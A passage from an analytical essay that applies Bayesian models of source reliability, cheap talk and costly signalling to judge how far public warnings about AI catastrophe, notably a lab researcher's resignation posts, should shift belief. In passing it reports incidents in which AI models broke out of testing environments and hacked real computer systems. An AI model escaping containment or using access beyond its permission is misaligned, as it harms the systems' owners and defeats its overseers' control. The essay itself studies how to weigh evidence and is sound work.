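The width of Freitas Groff's range supports them. The upper end, 1 in 6, is more than 1,600 times the lower end, 1 in 10,000, and the method has no agreed way to narrow the range. A government that presented one figure from it as *the* risk would be misleading its citizens.

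The alien example helps Narayanan and Kapoor less than it seems to. Readers doubt the 80% because they already think a landing very improbable, so they are using a prior, and few could say exactly where they got it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that it comes from a long history without alien landings. But history also contains no AI catastrophes, and people find that less reassuring because for nearly all of it there was no advanced AI. We may be like Hume's prince, whose uniform experience came from the wrong climate. If astronomers received a message they were confident was authentic, saying that a more advanced civilisation would arrive in 20 years, there would be no reference class for that either, and no government would treat the lack of one as a reason to ignore the message.

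If nobody can estimate the risk, then nobody can show that it is negligible either. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policies restricting AI are unnecessary and likely to make the risk worse. That is a confident judgment about a quantity they consider unknowable, and it needs the same kind of support as a confident warning. Forecasters make the more practical objection that numbers let others check a person's record. If someone gives 10% to each of a series of nearer and smaller events, others can count how many of them happen, but no outcome could show that a person who only called the risk "serious" was wrong.

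Their argument is strongest against officials who would quote a single probability to justify a law. A private listener deciding how far to believe Coxon has less to justify and can work with a range. With a likelihood ratio of 3, the two ends of Freitas Groff's range for extinction become 0.03% and 37.5%. Even if Coxon were a much better witness, with a ratio of 30, the range would still run from about 0.3% to about 86%.

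## How one warning changes belief in the claim and trust in the speaker

The ratios of 3 and 30 in these examples were assumed. A real listener has to work out the ratio from what they think of the speaker, which depends partly on the warning itself. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) give the example of an email in which a work acquaintance asks for money. The request is so improbable that the recipient starts to suspect a scam, and treats a message about the acquaintance's finances as evidence about who wrote it.

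Coxon's readers were in a similar position. Someone who thought AI catastrophe very unlikely could explain the posts by supposing either that the danger was greater than they had thought or that Coxon was an unreliable judge of it. The posts should make both explanations seem somewhat more likely, and a small model shows by how much.

### A source that may be guessing

The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, designed the model for laboratory instruments that may be broken, but it works equally well for people. It needs three numbers:

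- *h* is the listener's prior for the claim.
- *r* is the listener's trust, meaning their credence that the source is reliable, before the source speaks.
- *a* is the probability that an unreliable source would assert the claim anyway, whether or not it is true.

A reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable source's answer has no connection with the truth, but the source need not be lying. A sincere person with no insight into the question also counts as unreliable. After the source asserts the claim, Bayes' rule gives two results:

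new credence = *h*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) / [*h*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*)*a*]

new trust = *hr* / [*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*]

Suppose *r* and *a* are both 0.5 for the listener who starts at 2%. Out of 1,000 situations like this one, the claim is true in 20 and false in 980. The source is reliable in 10 of the 20 and in 490 of the 980.

| | Situations | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true, source reliable | 10 | 10 |
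| Claim true, source unreliable | 10 | 5 |
| Claim false, source reliable | 490 | 0 |
| Claim false, source unreliable | 490 | 245 |

The listener hears a warning in 260 of the situations. It is true in 15 of them, so credence rises to 5.8%. It comes from a reliable source in only 10, so trust falls from 50% to 3.8%. (The likelihood ratio is again 3, which is why the 5.8% is familiar.)

The listener's trust in the speaker falls only on this subject. The listener has concluded that the speaker probably can't tell whether a catastrophe is coming, which is no reason to doubt what the speaker says about colleagues or test results. The loss of trust may also be temporary. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found that people's trust in the source of an unlikely claim recovered when other, independent sources agreed (*The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, 2020).

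If the same listener hears an equally unknown speaker say that no catastrophe is coming, credence in catastrophe falls to 0.7% and trust in this speaker rises from 50% to 66%. The sceptic has shown no more knowledge than the person who gave the warning, and has gained trust only by agreeing with the listener.

### How often people would say it anyway

The result depends heavily on *a*. Here is the same listener, still starting at 2% with trust of 50%:

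| *a* | Likelihood ratio | New credence | New trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (a story anyone might repeat) | 2.1 | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| 0.05 (a claim few would invent) | 21 | 30% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 101 | 67% | 67% |

In the last row, trust has gone up even though the claim was improbable. The algebra shows that trust rises whenever *h*, the probability that the claim is true, is greater than *a*, the probability that an unreliable source would make it. Price's remark about lottery numbers that "excite wonder" was in effect about *a*.

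The value of *a* is high both for the bare claim that AI will kill everyone and for the claim that the danger is all hype. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", ends with the robots wiping out humanity, and films have retold the story ever since.

The listener heard of Coxon because of the posts, so *a* should reflect the chance that at least one person at an AI company would give such a warning without any special insight. That chance is fairly high, because AI companies employ thousands of people, and any such warning would spread widely on social media. If the listener had instead picked Coxon's name from a staff list beforehand and waited to see what happened, *a* should be much lower, since most engineers, well informed or not, never resign with a public warning of extinction.

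Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart in the summer of 2026, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their evaluations. For specific disclosures like these, *a* is low, as it is for other reports of one particular event, and the embarrassment to the companies lowers it further. It would be higher if companies were advertising danger to make their products look powerful, as some sceptics suspect, but that depends on their motives, which need separate treatment.

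A disclosure like this is also a different kind of evidence, because it is about an incident rather than the catastrophe itself. Bovens and Hartmann's full model allows for this by putting a "test consequence" between the claim and the report. Suppose, for illustration, that such an escape was 90% likely to have happened by now if a catastrophe is coming and 30% likely if it isn't. With trust at 50% and *a* at 0.05, the listener should be about 90% sure that the escape happened, and trust in the company's reports of such incidents should rise to 86%. But credence in catastrophe rises only from 2% to 5.2%. Even a listener who had watched the escape happen would reach only 5.8%, because an escape would also be fairly likely if no catastrophe were coming.

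Bovens and Hartmann also prove that a second alarming finding from the same source can make a listener less convinced of a catastrophe than the first one did. Suppose a campaigner announces two findings, each with a 40% chance of being real if a catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't. An unreliable campaigner would announce such a finding 90% of the time. The listener's credence in the catastrophe rises from 2% to 2.7% after the first announcement, then drops to 2.4% after the second, because trust in the campaigner has fallen to less than 1%.

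The model suits claims that are plainly true or false, and much of the testimony about AI is less clear-cut. For example, Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10%, and humanity's survival would not prove him wrong. A listener can apply the model to his statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. That statement is either true or false, and an uninformed head of alignment would be unlikely to make it up about his own employer. The model also assumes that a reliable source never errs, so anyone who answers yes one day and no the next must be unreliable, and the listener should ignore both answers. That would be a bad way to judge Hinton, whose estimates have varied, because a good forecaster changes an estimate when the evidence changes.

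### Sources that are systematically wrong

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the worst a source can be is useless. The Swedish philosopher Erik Olsson developed a model with Staffan Angere in which a source can be worse than that. As Vallinder and Olsson (2014), in *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*, set it out, a source's reliability is the probability that it gives the right answer. At 1 it is always right, at 0.5 it might as well toss a coin, and at 0 it is always wrong. The listener doesn't know the true figure and so spreads their credence over the whole range. Trust is now the average of that spread, *M*, and a warning changes credence as follows:

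new credence = *Mh* / [*Mh* + (1 − *M*)(1 − *h*)]

The likelihood ratio is *M* / (1 − *M*). If *M* is below 0.5, the ratio is below 1, so the warning counts against the claim. Philosophers call such a source anti-reliable. For example, if a man who always lies tells a traveller to go left at a fork, the traveller should go right.

The traveller's reasoning works only because the liar knows the road. A source can be wrong more often than chance only if it has some information about the truth and reverses it, either on purpose or through a fixed fault, such as a thermometer with the ends of its scale swapped. Someone who knows nothing will be right about as often as a coin flip. *Disagreement Spillovers* (2024) reaches a similar result with a model of political messages, in which doubts about a speaker's competence only weaken the message, but doubts about the speaker's aims can push belief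 the opposite way.

Distrusting Amodei or Trump on AI catastrophe should at most move the likelihood ratio for his statement to 1, which leaves belief in the claim unchanged. Some people go further and conclude that the danger must be invented because Amodei, who has a product to sell, warns of it, or that it must be real because Trump calls it a hoax. Both inferences require a speaker who knows whether a catastrophe is coming, and neither man does. Inferring the opposite of a statement makes more sense when the speaker knows the truth, as when a company denies an incident in its own laboratory, and then only if the company has a history of false denials.

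Listeners can also come to treat what a source says as evidence for the opposite without any such grounds. Suppose a listener initially gives the claim a 2% probability and thinks the speaker is probably somewhat reliable, with an average estimate of 0.67 (a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 1). The speaker gives three warnings, each with a new reason, and the listener updates both numbers after each one.

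| | Credence in the claim | Trust in the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2% | 0.67 |
| After one warning | 3.9% | 0.51 |
| After two | 4.1% | 0.41 |
| After three | 2.9% | lower still |

The third warning has made the listener less worried, although nobody has shown that the speaker was wrong about anything. Vallinder and Olsson describe a similar "spiral of distrust" in people who lose confidence in their own investigations after a run of bad luck.

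Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, explain that the error comes from storing credence and trust as two separate numbers. The listener then loses the connection between them, which is that if the claim is true, the speaker has been right every time. A listener who considered all three warnings together would get a likelihood ratio of 4 and a credence of 7.5%. So anyone who starts to find a speaker's warnings reassuring should return to their original prior and weigh all of the speaker's statements together.

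### What people do in experiments

*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a source affects how people judge a claim, and whether the claim also affects how they judge the source. Participants read short scenarios, such as one in which Michael says that Valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Michael was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, and in other versions he recommended drinking plenty of fluids instead. All ratings ran from 0 to 10.

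- **Effect of the source on the claim.** Ninety-nine people, mostly recruited through mailing lists at Lund University in Sweden, rated how convincing each claim was before and after learning who made it. Reliable sources raised the rating by 1.84 points on average, and unreliable ones *lowered* it by 0.72. Among 79 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the changes were +2.23 and −1.73.
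- **Effect of the claim on the source.** Another 131 people rated the source before and after reading the claim. Expected claims raised the source's rating by 0.45 and unexpected ones lowered it by 1.12. When the team repeated this with 79 people on Mechanical Turk, expected claims again helped (+0.51), but the result for unexpected claims was inconclusive (−0.2, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.22).
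- **Carry-over to a later claim.** The last experiment divided 416 people into three groups and never mentioned reliability. Two groups read a first claim, either expected or unexpected, and then rated a second, neutral claim from the same source. The third group saw only the neutral claim. People who had read an expected claim rated the neutral one 0.64 points higher than people who had read an unexpected one.

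The last experiment is the most relevant to AI. Participants found the first claim surprising but had no evidence that it was false, and they still trusted the speaker less on a different subject. Someone who finds Coxon's forecast absurd will probably also trust Coxon less about how models behave in tests, a subject on which Coxon is much more reliable.

Collins and colleagues take the drop in ratings after unreliable sources as evidence that people treat some sources as anti-reliable, meaning that they take the source's word as evidence for the opposite, as Olsson's model allows. They may be right, but the experiment can't settle it. Participants first read each claim with no speaker attached, and may have found it more believable because it appeared in a university survey. Learning that it came from a drug addict could remove that added belief without making the addict's word count as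 evidence against the claim. The experiment also averaged across sources that differ in the most important respect, whether they have a reason to mislead. The sources, listed in an earlier conference paper of the same title (2015), include an oven salesperson working on commission, who has such a reason, and a five-year-old with a toy weather station, who does not.

Neither model includes a source's political leaning as a separate factor. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* does, and it correctly predicted that people find a source more persuasive when its claim goes against that leaning.

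### Testimony cannot vouch for itself

Even if people do update their trust in this way, it may not bring them closer to the truth. Merdes and colleagues tested this by simulation. In each run, a single source made ten reports on whether a claim was true, and a simulated listener updated after each one. The researchers varied both the source's true reliability and the share of runs in which the claim was true from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and ran every combination 1,000 times. They compared listeners using each of the two models with a listener whose trust stayed fixed at about two-thirds, and scored them all on how far their final credence was from the truth.

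When the listeners began with no idea whether the claim was true, updating trust made almost no difference to their accuracy. None of them could detect a consistent liar. A listener who starts mildly trusting mistakes ten consistent lies for ten truths, because consistency is the only evidence they have. A listener using Olsson's model who starts neutral learns nothing, since a source with an average reliability of exactly 0.5 can't change their credence.

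The researchers then gave the listeners the correct base rate as their prior. This helped Olsson's listener recognise unreliable sources, especially when the claim was nearly always true or nearly always false. But in these extreme cases, if the source was very good, Olsson's listener did worse than the one with fixed trust, because the strong prior led it to dismiss accurate reports. A person who is almost certain that AI is harmless is in the same position when warned by someone who knows better. Nobody can supply the correct base rate for AI, as the range of reference classes showed.

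Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the problem of working out a source's reliability from its reports alone. Weighing all the reports together avoids the spiral of distrust, but the answer then depends on the listener's initial trust, however many reports follow. In an earlier study, *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019), the same team of von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn found somewhat better results for listeners who also communicate with one another, but were unsure how to interpret them.

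### How two reasonable people come to distrust opposite camps

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 2% chance of AI catastrophe and Sam thinks there is an 80% chance. Both hear a campaigner say that a catastrophe is coming and a sceptic say that it isn't. They know nothing about either speaker and give each a trust of 50%, with *a* at 0.5. Under Bovens and Hartmann's model, the two statements cancel out and neither listener changes their mind about AI. But both change their minds about the speakers:

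| | Ruth | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in catastrophe, before and after | 2% | 80% |
| Trust in the campaigner afterwards | 1.3% | 53% |
| Trust in the sceptic afterwards | 65% | 13% |

Ruth and Sam then face a new question, such as whether a particular model is safe to run unsupervised, and both start at 50%. The campaigner says the model is unsafe and the sceptic says it is safe. If Ruth and Sam assume that each speaker's reliability carries over from the earlier question, Ruth should put the chance that the model is unsafe at 18% and Sam should put it at 70%, without either making an arithmetic mistake.

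The same thing happens in larger groups. Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018) simulated groups of people who communicate and update by Bayes' rule, and found that the groups polarised under a broad range of conditions. *Knowledge through social networks* reports that a group whose members all start out alike can split if they judge sources by their own expectations and their outside evidence is not very reliable. These simulations show that a divided public is not proof that one side is irrational, but they do not show that Bayesian reasoning must divide the public over AI, because real people have more to go on, including each other's arguments.

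Researchers disagree about whether this counts as confirmation bias. Noor and Yang say that a form of it arises naturally from incomplete trust. Vallinder and Olsson had earlier argued that their own model treats expected and unexpected messages symmetrically and is therefore free of any objectionable bias. Ruth's update is defensible, but she could easily misuse the result. She can't defend her view that catastrophe is unlikely by saying that the people who predict it are unreliable. Her only evidence that they are unreliable is that they predict something she thinks unlikely, so she would be counting her prior twice. Sam would make the same mistake if he cited the sceptics' poor judgment to defend his view.

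To break the deadlock, Ruth and Sam need evidence about the speakers that doesn't depend on what either of them already believes about catastrophe. Merdes and colleagues give the example of pregnancy tests, which people trust because someone compared the results with actual pregnancies. For AI, the comparison has to use questions that can be settled sooner, with answers both camps will accept, such as whether a reported escape happened as described or whether the next model can do what someone predicted.

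Suppose the campaigner answers five such questions, and an unreliable speaker would have an even chance of getting each one right. If all five answers are correct, Ruth's trust in the campaigner rises from 1.3% to 30%, and her credence in catastrophe rises from 2% to 31%. If even one is wrong, Sam's credence falls from 80% to 57%. These large changes depend on the model's assumption that a speaker who is reliable about small questions is also reliable about catastrophe, which may not be true of real speakers. The check also fails if Ruth and Sam can't agree on who marks the answers. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside each company could mark them, but only if people who distrust Amodei have a say in choosing the evaluators.

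## What a speaker stands to gain or lose

The unreliable source in Bovens and Hartmann's model has no motives, but the people who talk about AI catastrophe own shares, draw salaries, sell books and run for office, and listeners often dismiss them for it. "He would say that" is a reasonable complaint, but it can mean that the speaker is lying, that he is exaggerating, or that he sincerely believes something because it suits him. These weaken his testimony to different degrees, and evidence that clears him of one may not clear him of another.

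### Lying, exaggerating and sincere bias

Suppose an employee of an AI company privately becomes convinced of the danger in 60% of the cases where a catastrophe is coming and in 20% of the cases where it isn't. If the employee always says what they believe, a warning has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the listener's probability of catastrophe from 2% to 5.8%, as before.

Now suppose that warnings bring fame or money, and that half of the employees who are not convinced would give one anyway. The listener hears a warning in 80% of the true cases (60% plus half of the other 40%) and in 60% of the false ones (20% plus half of the other 80%). The ratio falls to 1.33, and the listener's final probability is 2.6%.

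Exaggeration does less harm. Suppose the 60% consists of 30% who are alarmed and 30% who are mildly worried, and the 20% consists of 5% who are alarmed and 15% who are mildly worried. If everyone is honest, "I am alarmed" has a ratio of 6 and "I am mildly worried" has a ratio of 2. If everyone with any worry claims to be alarmed, the ratio for that claim is 3, and the listener ends at 5.8% instead of the 10.9% they would reach after an honest "I am alarmed". The listener still learns something from the claim, but can no longer tell mild worry from severe.

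In the last case, everyone says what they believe. Half of the staff were convinced before they joined and would stay convinced whatever they saw, and the other half follow the evidence as before. The listener hears warnings in 80% of the true cases and 60% of the false ones. The ratio is again 1.33, so the staff who were already convinced weaken the warning exactly as much as the liars did. A job can also bias people who arrive undecided. It is flattering to think that your work could decide the fate of humanity, and comforting to think that it won't kill anyone, so the bias can run in either direction.

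### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, isn't committed to anything by it, and the listener can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much cheap talk can convey when the two sides want different things. In their best-known example, adapted here to AI, the danger lies somewhere between 0 and 1, every level is equally likely, and only the speaker knows the actual level. The listener wants precautions that match the danger, while the speaker wants precautions that exceed it by a fixed amount, *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the precautions taken and those it wants.

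The speaker can't credibly report the exact number. If the listener took reports at face value, the speaker would inflate them, and a listener who knew this would stop taking them at face value. The speaker can therefore make only vague statements credibly. When *b* is 0.1, the most informative conversation possible has two messages, "low" for any danger below 0.3 and "high" for any danger above it. The listener responds to each with precautions at the middle of its range, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A speaker who knows that the danger is exactly 0.3 wants precautions of 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, and so has no reason to prefer either message. Below 0.3 the speaker does better with "low", and above it with "high", so the speaker has no reason to lie.

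The largest possible number of messages, *N*, is the highest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. When *b* is 0.25 or more, *N* is 1, so the speaker sends the same message whatever the danger and the listener learns nothing.

The word "high" covers 70% of the range in this example, so it conveys little information. If the speaker instead wants too few precautions by the same amount, the dividing line moves to 0.7, and "low" becomes the vague message while "high" becomes the informative one. Crawford and Sobel assume that the listener knows which way the speaker leans. AI companies' leanings are often unclear, because a chief executive may gain both from awe at the product and from calm among customers.

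A speaker can make a warning more credible by giving something up to make it, if people who don't believe the warning are less willing to do the same. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed that a degree can be good evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing, provided that able people find it easier to get one. Suppose that giving a warning means losing a year's pay, and that this cuts the share of unconvinced employees who would give one from 50% to 5%, while the convinced still speak. The likelihood ratio recovers from 1.33 to 2.58, and the listener's probability of catastrophe ends at 5.0%.

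A statement is usually more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest. American courts usually refuse to hear second-hand reports of what someone said, but they make an exception for a statement so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would make it only if they believed it. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months, convinced that the AI companies were hugely overvalued, while still holding about $700,000 of OpenAI equity. Ho loses money if people believe him, unlike an investor betting against OpenAI, who might say the same thing for profit.

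The courts' test is whether the speaker *believed* the statement, and a sacrifice proves no more than that. In the example, a sacrifice can bring the ratio back towards 3, the value of an honest warning. The ratio could go higher if only the most alarmed employees would make the sacrifice, because that would also undo the exaggeration. But a sacrifice doesn't correct for employees who were already convinced when they arrived, since they would make it as readily as anyone.

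| Who would give the warning | Likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Only those the evidence convinced | 3 | 5.8% |
| Also half of the unconvinced | 1.33 | 2.6% |
| The same, but a sacrifice deters most of the unconvinced | 2.58 | 5.0% |
| Half the staff arrived convinced | 1.33 | 2.6% |
| Half the staff arrived convinced, and speaking requires a sacrifice | 1.33 | 2.6% |

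### Whether talk of doom is marketing

When Hubinger publicly backed Coxon, many people saw it as either a blunder or what Axios called "a calculated dose of fear marketing". Anthropic was weeks away from an IPO that might value it at $2 trillion. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, ten weeks after Coxon's posts, and *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that they rose 17% that day.

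The science writer Philip Ball makes a more careful version of the charge in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith, but thinks alarm can become "a kind of salesmanship", because a technology that could wipe out civilisation must be very powerful. He also cites Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, for the view that talk of extinction can be a smokescreen, intended or not, for harms such as fraud and deepfakes.

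A month later, Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. He says the companies cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else could understand, and did it so well that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves". He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". On this view, the staff are sincere, but their industry has taught them and everyone else to regard its products as godlike.

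There is good evidence against deliberate deception. People who fake alarm to sell a product should sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon reported that his executives sounded more frightened in private, and he is a good witness to what his colleagues say there. Hubinger, Marks and Benton supported his account while still working at Anthropic. paddo adds that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time "calls for extreme caution", and that two members of OpenAI's safety staff said in a personal capacity that the companies should slow down. The newsletter Obsolete remarked that none of this was news to AI insiders.

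The content of the warnings is also odd for an advertisement. It is hard to see why a company would want its own head of alignment science to announce that it has no plan for controlling its next product, even if it might want the public to think its product dangerously powerful. Anthropic's official statement, which paddo quotes, mentions "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", which is much closer to how companies usually advertise. The fear also predates the product. Ball himself traces it to Stephen Hawking and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and neither man was selling a chatbot.

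The flotation is weaker evidence than either side might like. Its success is consistent with the warnings having been a sales campaign, but the buyers had many other reasons to want the shares, and nobody knows what the price would have been if Hubinger had said nothing. The result does suggest that his candour cost Anthropic less than one might have guessed, so his openness is weaker evidence that he was sincere.

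Private fear, agreement among colleagues and resignations all show that people believe what they say. Ball already grants this, so none of it answers his second article. His better argument is about what they know. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked outside systems. Ball complained that he could have made up that story himself, without inside knowledge. If Coxon's forecast rests only on that public incident, a listener who has already taken the incident into account should barely raise their estimate of the risk on hearing that it frightened Coxon.

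The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, published a post that September titled *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*. The title disputes the forecast, which could be wrong even if everyone who made it was honest. Critics who treat being wrong and being dishonest as the same complaint weaken their own case, because evidence that Coxon was sincere then looks like evidence that he was right.

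### Coxon's pay, publicity and earlier views

The headline on the Associated Press story in Fortune refers to what Coxon saw in "3 years of working at the lab", but he worked at two labs in that time, OpenAI and Anthropic. He spent four months at Anthropic, which makes him a weaker witness to how that company works but hardly affects what he can say about OpenAI.

Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon left before then. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. We have only his word for this, but Anthropic could easily contradict it if it were false. If it is true, it rules out the crudest version of the marketing charge, that he was talking up his own shares. It also makes his departure a costlier signal than those of earlier researchers who, as Axios points out, had presumably received their stock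 before resigning over safety. It is hard to say how much costlier without knowing how many shares he gave up.

His remaining OpenAI equity gives him mixed incentives. It would probably lose value if governments halted AI development, as he suggested they might have to. It might gain value if his posts damaged only Anthropic, but he accused OpenAI too.

How Coxon's publicity was arranged is in dispute. According to paddo, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared, so he had obviously spoken to a reporter in advance, as many people who resign with a message do. The online publication Pirate Wires made a more serious allegation, and SmokingJoe (2026) reposted its summary on the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. Citing unnamed sources, Pirate Wires alleged that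 DEY., a public relations firm with many clients in AI safety, was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation. One source also claimed that the firm had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

This remains an allegation. If it is true, the help itself changes little, since a sincere warning is still sincere when a publicist promotes it. Coxon's denial would be more damaging, because he knows who arranged his interviews and a false denial would be a lie or a serious evasion. Listeners would have reason to trust him less about private conversations they can't check, but no new reason to doubt Hubinger. The next section considers whether the people a publicist books count as separate witnesses.

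The allegation that would matter most for Coxon's forecast is that he already feared AI catastrophe before he worked in AI. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, calls him a long-time "doomer" who joined the companies to change them from within. In 2021, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken effective altruist money. According to the Capital Research Center's reading of a foundation's filings, one of that movement's main funders gave him a $20,159 scholarship in 2022. Goertzel admits that the exact figure is "online gossip". He also thinks that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt, so he is accusing him of prior conviction and good timing rather than pretence.

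A fellowship and a scholarship are weak evidence of what someone thought about superintelligence. Goertzel also has an interest here, since he has spent decades trying to build AGI and would like people to fear it less. But suppose Goertzel is right. If nothing Coxon saw could have changed his mind, the ratio for his forecast is 1, and his forfeited shares make no difference. If three years inside the companies would have reassured him in 40% of the cases where no catastrophe is coming, and in only 10% of the cases where one is, the ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the listener's estimate rises to 3.0%. Coxon's reports of what colleagues say and how models behave in tests depend less on any of this.

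### Anthropic's training delay

When Amodei told CNN that he mostly agreed with Coxon, paddo complained that the remark "cost nothing and changed nothing". On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced a step that did require a sacrifice. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He added that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research was continuing.

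The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has warned of rapid AI progress, modelled the effect of the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). Its median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later. Such a small effect is unsurprising because Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments and its rivals have not stopped.

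That estimate measures how much good the delay does, not how much it reveals about Anthropic's beliefs. Spending a fortune on a precaution would show that a company was worried even if the precaution turned out to be useless. To judge the signal, a listener has to estimate how likely an unworried company would be to do the same thing. Better security also protects trade secrets, and a newly listed company that is asking for legislation has reasons to look responsible. As Karpf noted, Amodei runs the company that is winning the race, and a company in the lead can give up six weeks and still be ahead.

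Suppose a worried company would order such a delay half the time and an unworried one a quarter of the time. If companies become worried as often as the employees in the earlier example, the listener should expect a delay in 40% of the cases where a catastrophe is coming and 30% of the cases where it isn't, a ratio of 1.33. The delay is only slightly better evidence than the CNN interview. A delay long enough to let a rival overtake Anthropic would be far more convincing, because an unworried company would almost never accept it.

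David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example by getting rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. If Sacks is right, Anthropic profits from asking for regulation, so the request is weak evidence of what Amodei believes.

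The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Risk assessments and outside testing cost a small company a larger share of its budget than a big one, so a dominant company might welcome them. But Amodei also proposed that governments should be able to block risky training runs, and that companies should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Those rules would bind the leading companies first. The training delay fits the charge least well because it restrains only Anthropic, though it might be an easy way to win support for rules that restrain everyone. A rule can also enrich Anthropic and still be necessary. If the charge is true, the likelihood ratio for Amodei's advocacy returns to about 1, which leaves the listener at their prior. Sacks's remark is also cheap talk, and he serves an administration that opposes strict regulation.

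### People who profit from reassurance

Chipmakers sell the processors that companies use to train AI, and a pause in training would hurt them badly. Suppose that nine in ten chip executives who were privately convinced of the danger would reassure the public anyway, along with every executive who was not convinced. If, as before, 60% are convinced when a catastrophe is coming and 20% when it isn't, the listener will hear reassurance in 94% of the cases where a catastrophe is coming and 98% of the cases where it isn't. The ratio is 0.96, so reassurance lowers the listener's credence from 2% to 1.9%. Reassurance from an honest, disinterested person with the same knowledge would lower it to 1.0%. But a warning from one of these executives would have a ratio of 3, the same as a warning from the disinterested person.

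A listener who discounts Amodei because he has something to sell should discount Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, at least as heavily when he plays down the danger. The listener should also check that Huang said what he is quoted as saying. A quotation in which he calls Coxon's posts "outlandish" circulated that September, but paddo could not find an original source for it.

Investors and AI companies also pay for political influence. Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums), has $125 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI laws. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Their spending is a costly signal that they want light regulation, but they could want it because they think AI is safe, because they expect the laws to be bad, or because the laws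 would cost them money.

Tom's Hardware reported on a more dubious operation, a news site called Acutus that used bots posing as journalists to request interviews. An investigator found a possible link to the super PAC Leading the Future, but the evidence is thin. People had shared the site's articles on X only four times, and about half of that activity came from the head of a publicity firm. The firm lists as a client a consultancy whose chief executive co-founded the super PAC. This shows that someone went to some trouble to imitate independent journalism, but not that OpenAI or the super PAC ordered it.

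People in the AI industry do not all want the public to believe the same thing. OpenAI's president, for example, is paying to fight regulation while its chief scientist calls for extreme caution. Safety groups also have mixed financial interests. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, the non-profit group that investigated the OpenAI agents' attack, runs on a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. The next wave of such money, about $40 billion a year, depends on two stock market listings. Safety groups therefore need donors to think AI is dangerous, but they also benefit when AI companies prosper, and a warning that wrecked Anthropic's flotation would have cost some of them a lot of money.

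Sceptics such as Ball, Bender and Marcus do not sell chips, but all have taken public positions that would be embarrassing to give up. Bender co-wrote the book *The AI Con*. Soares and Yudkowsky made a similar commitment on the other side with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Readers should expect to learn little when any of them repeats a published position. Carlini's admission that he had been right about GPT-2 for the wrong reasons is more informative, because he was giving up an argument he had once wanted to make.

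### When silence means little

AI companies employ thousands of people, and most have never given a warning. Their silence is reassuring only if worried employees would have spoken up.

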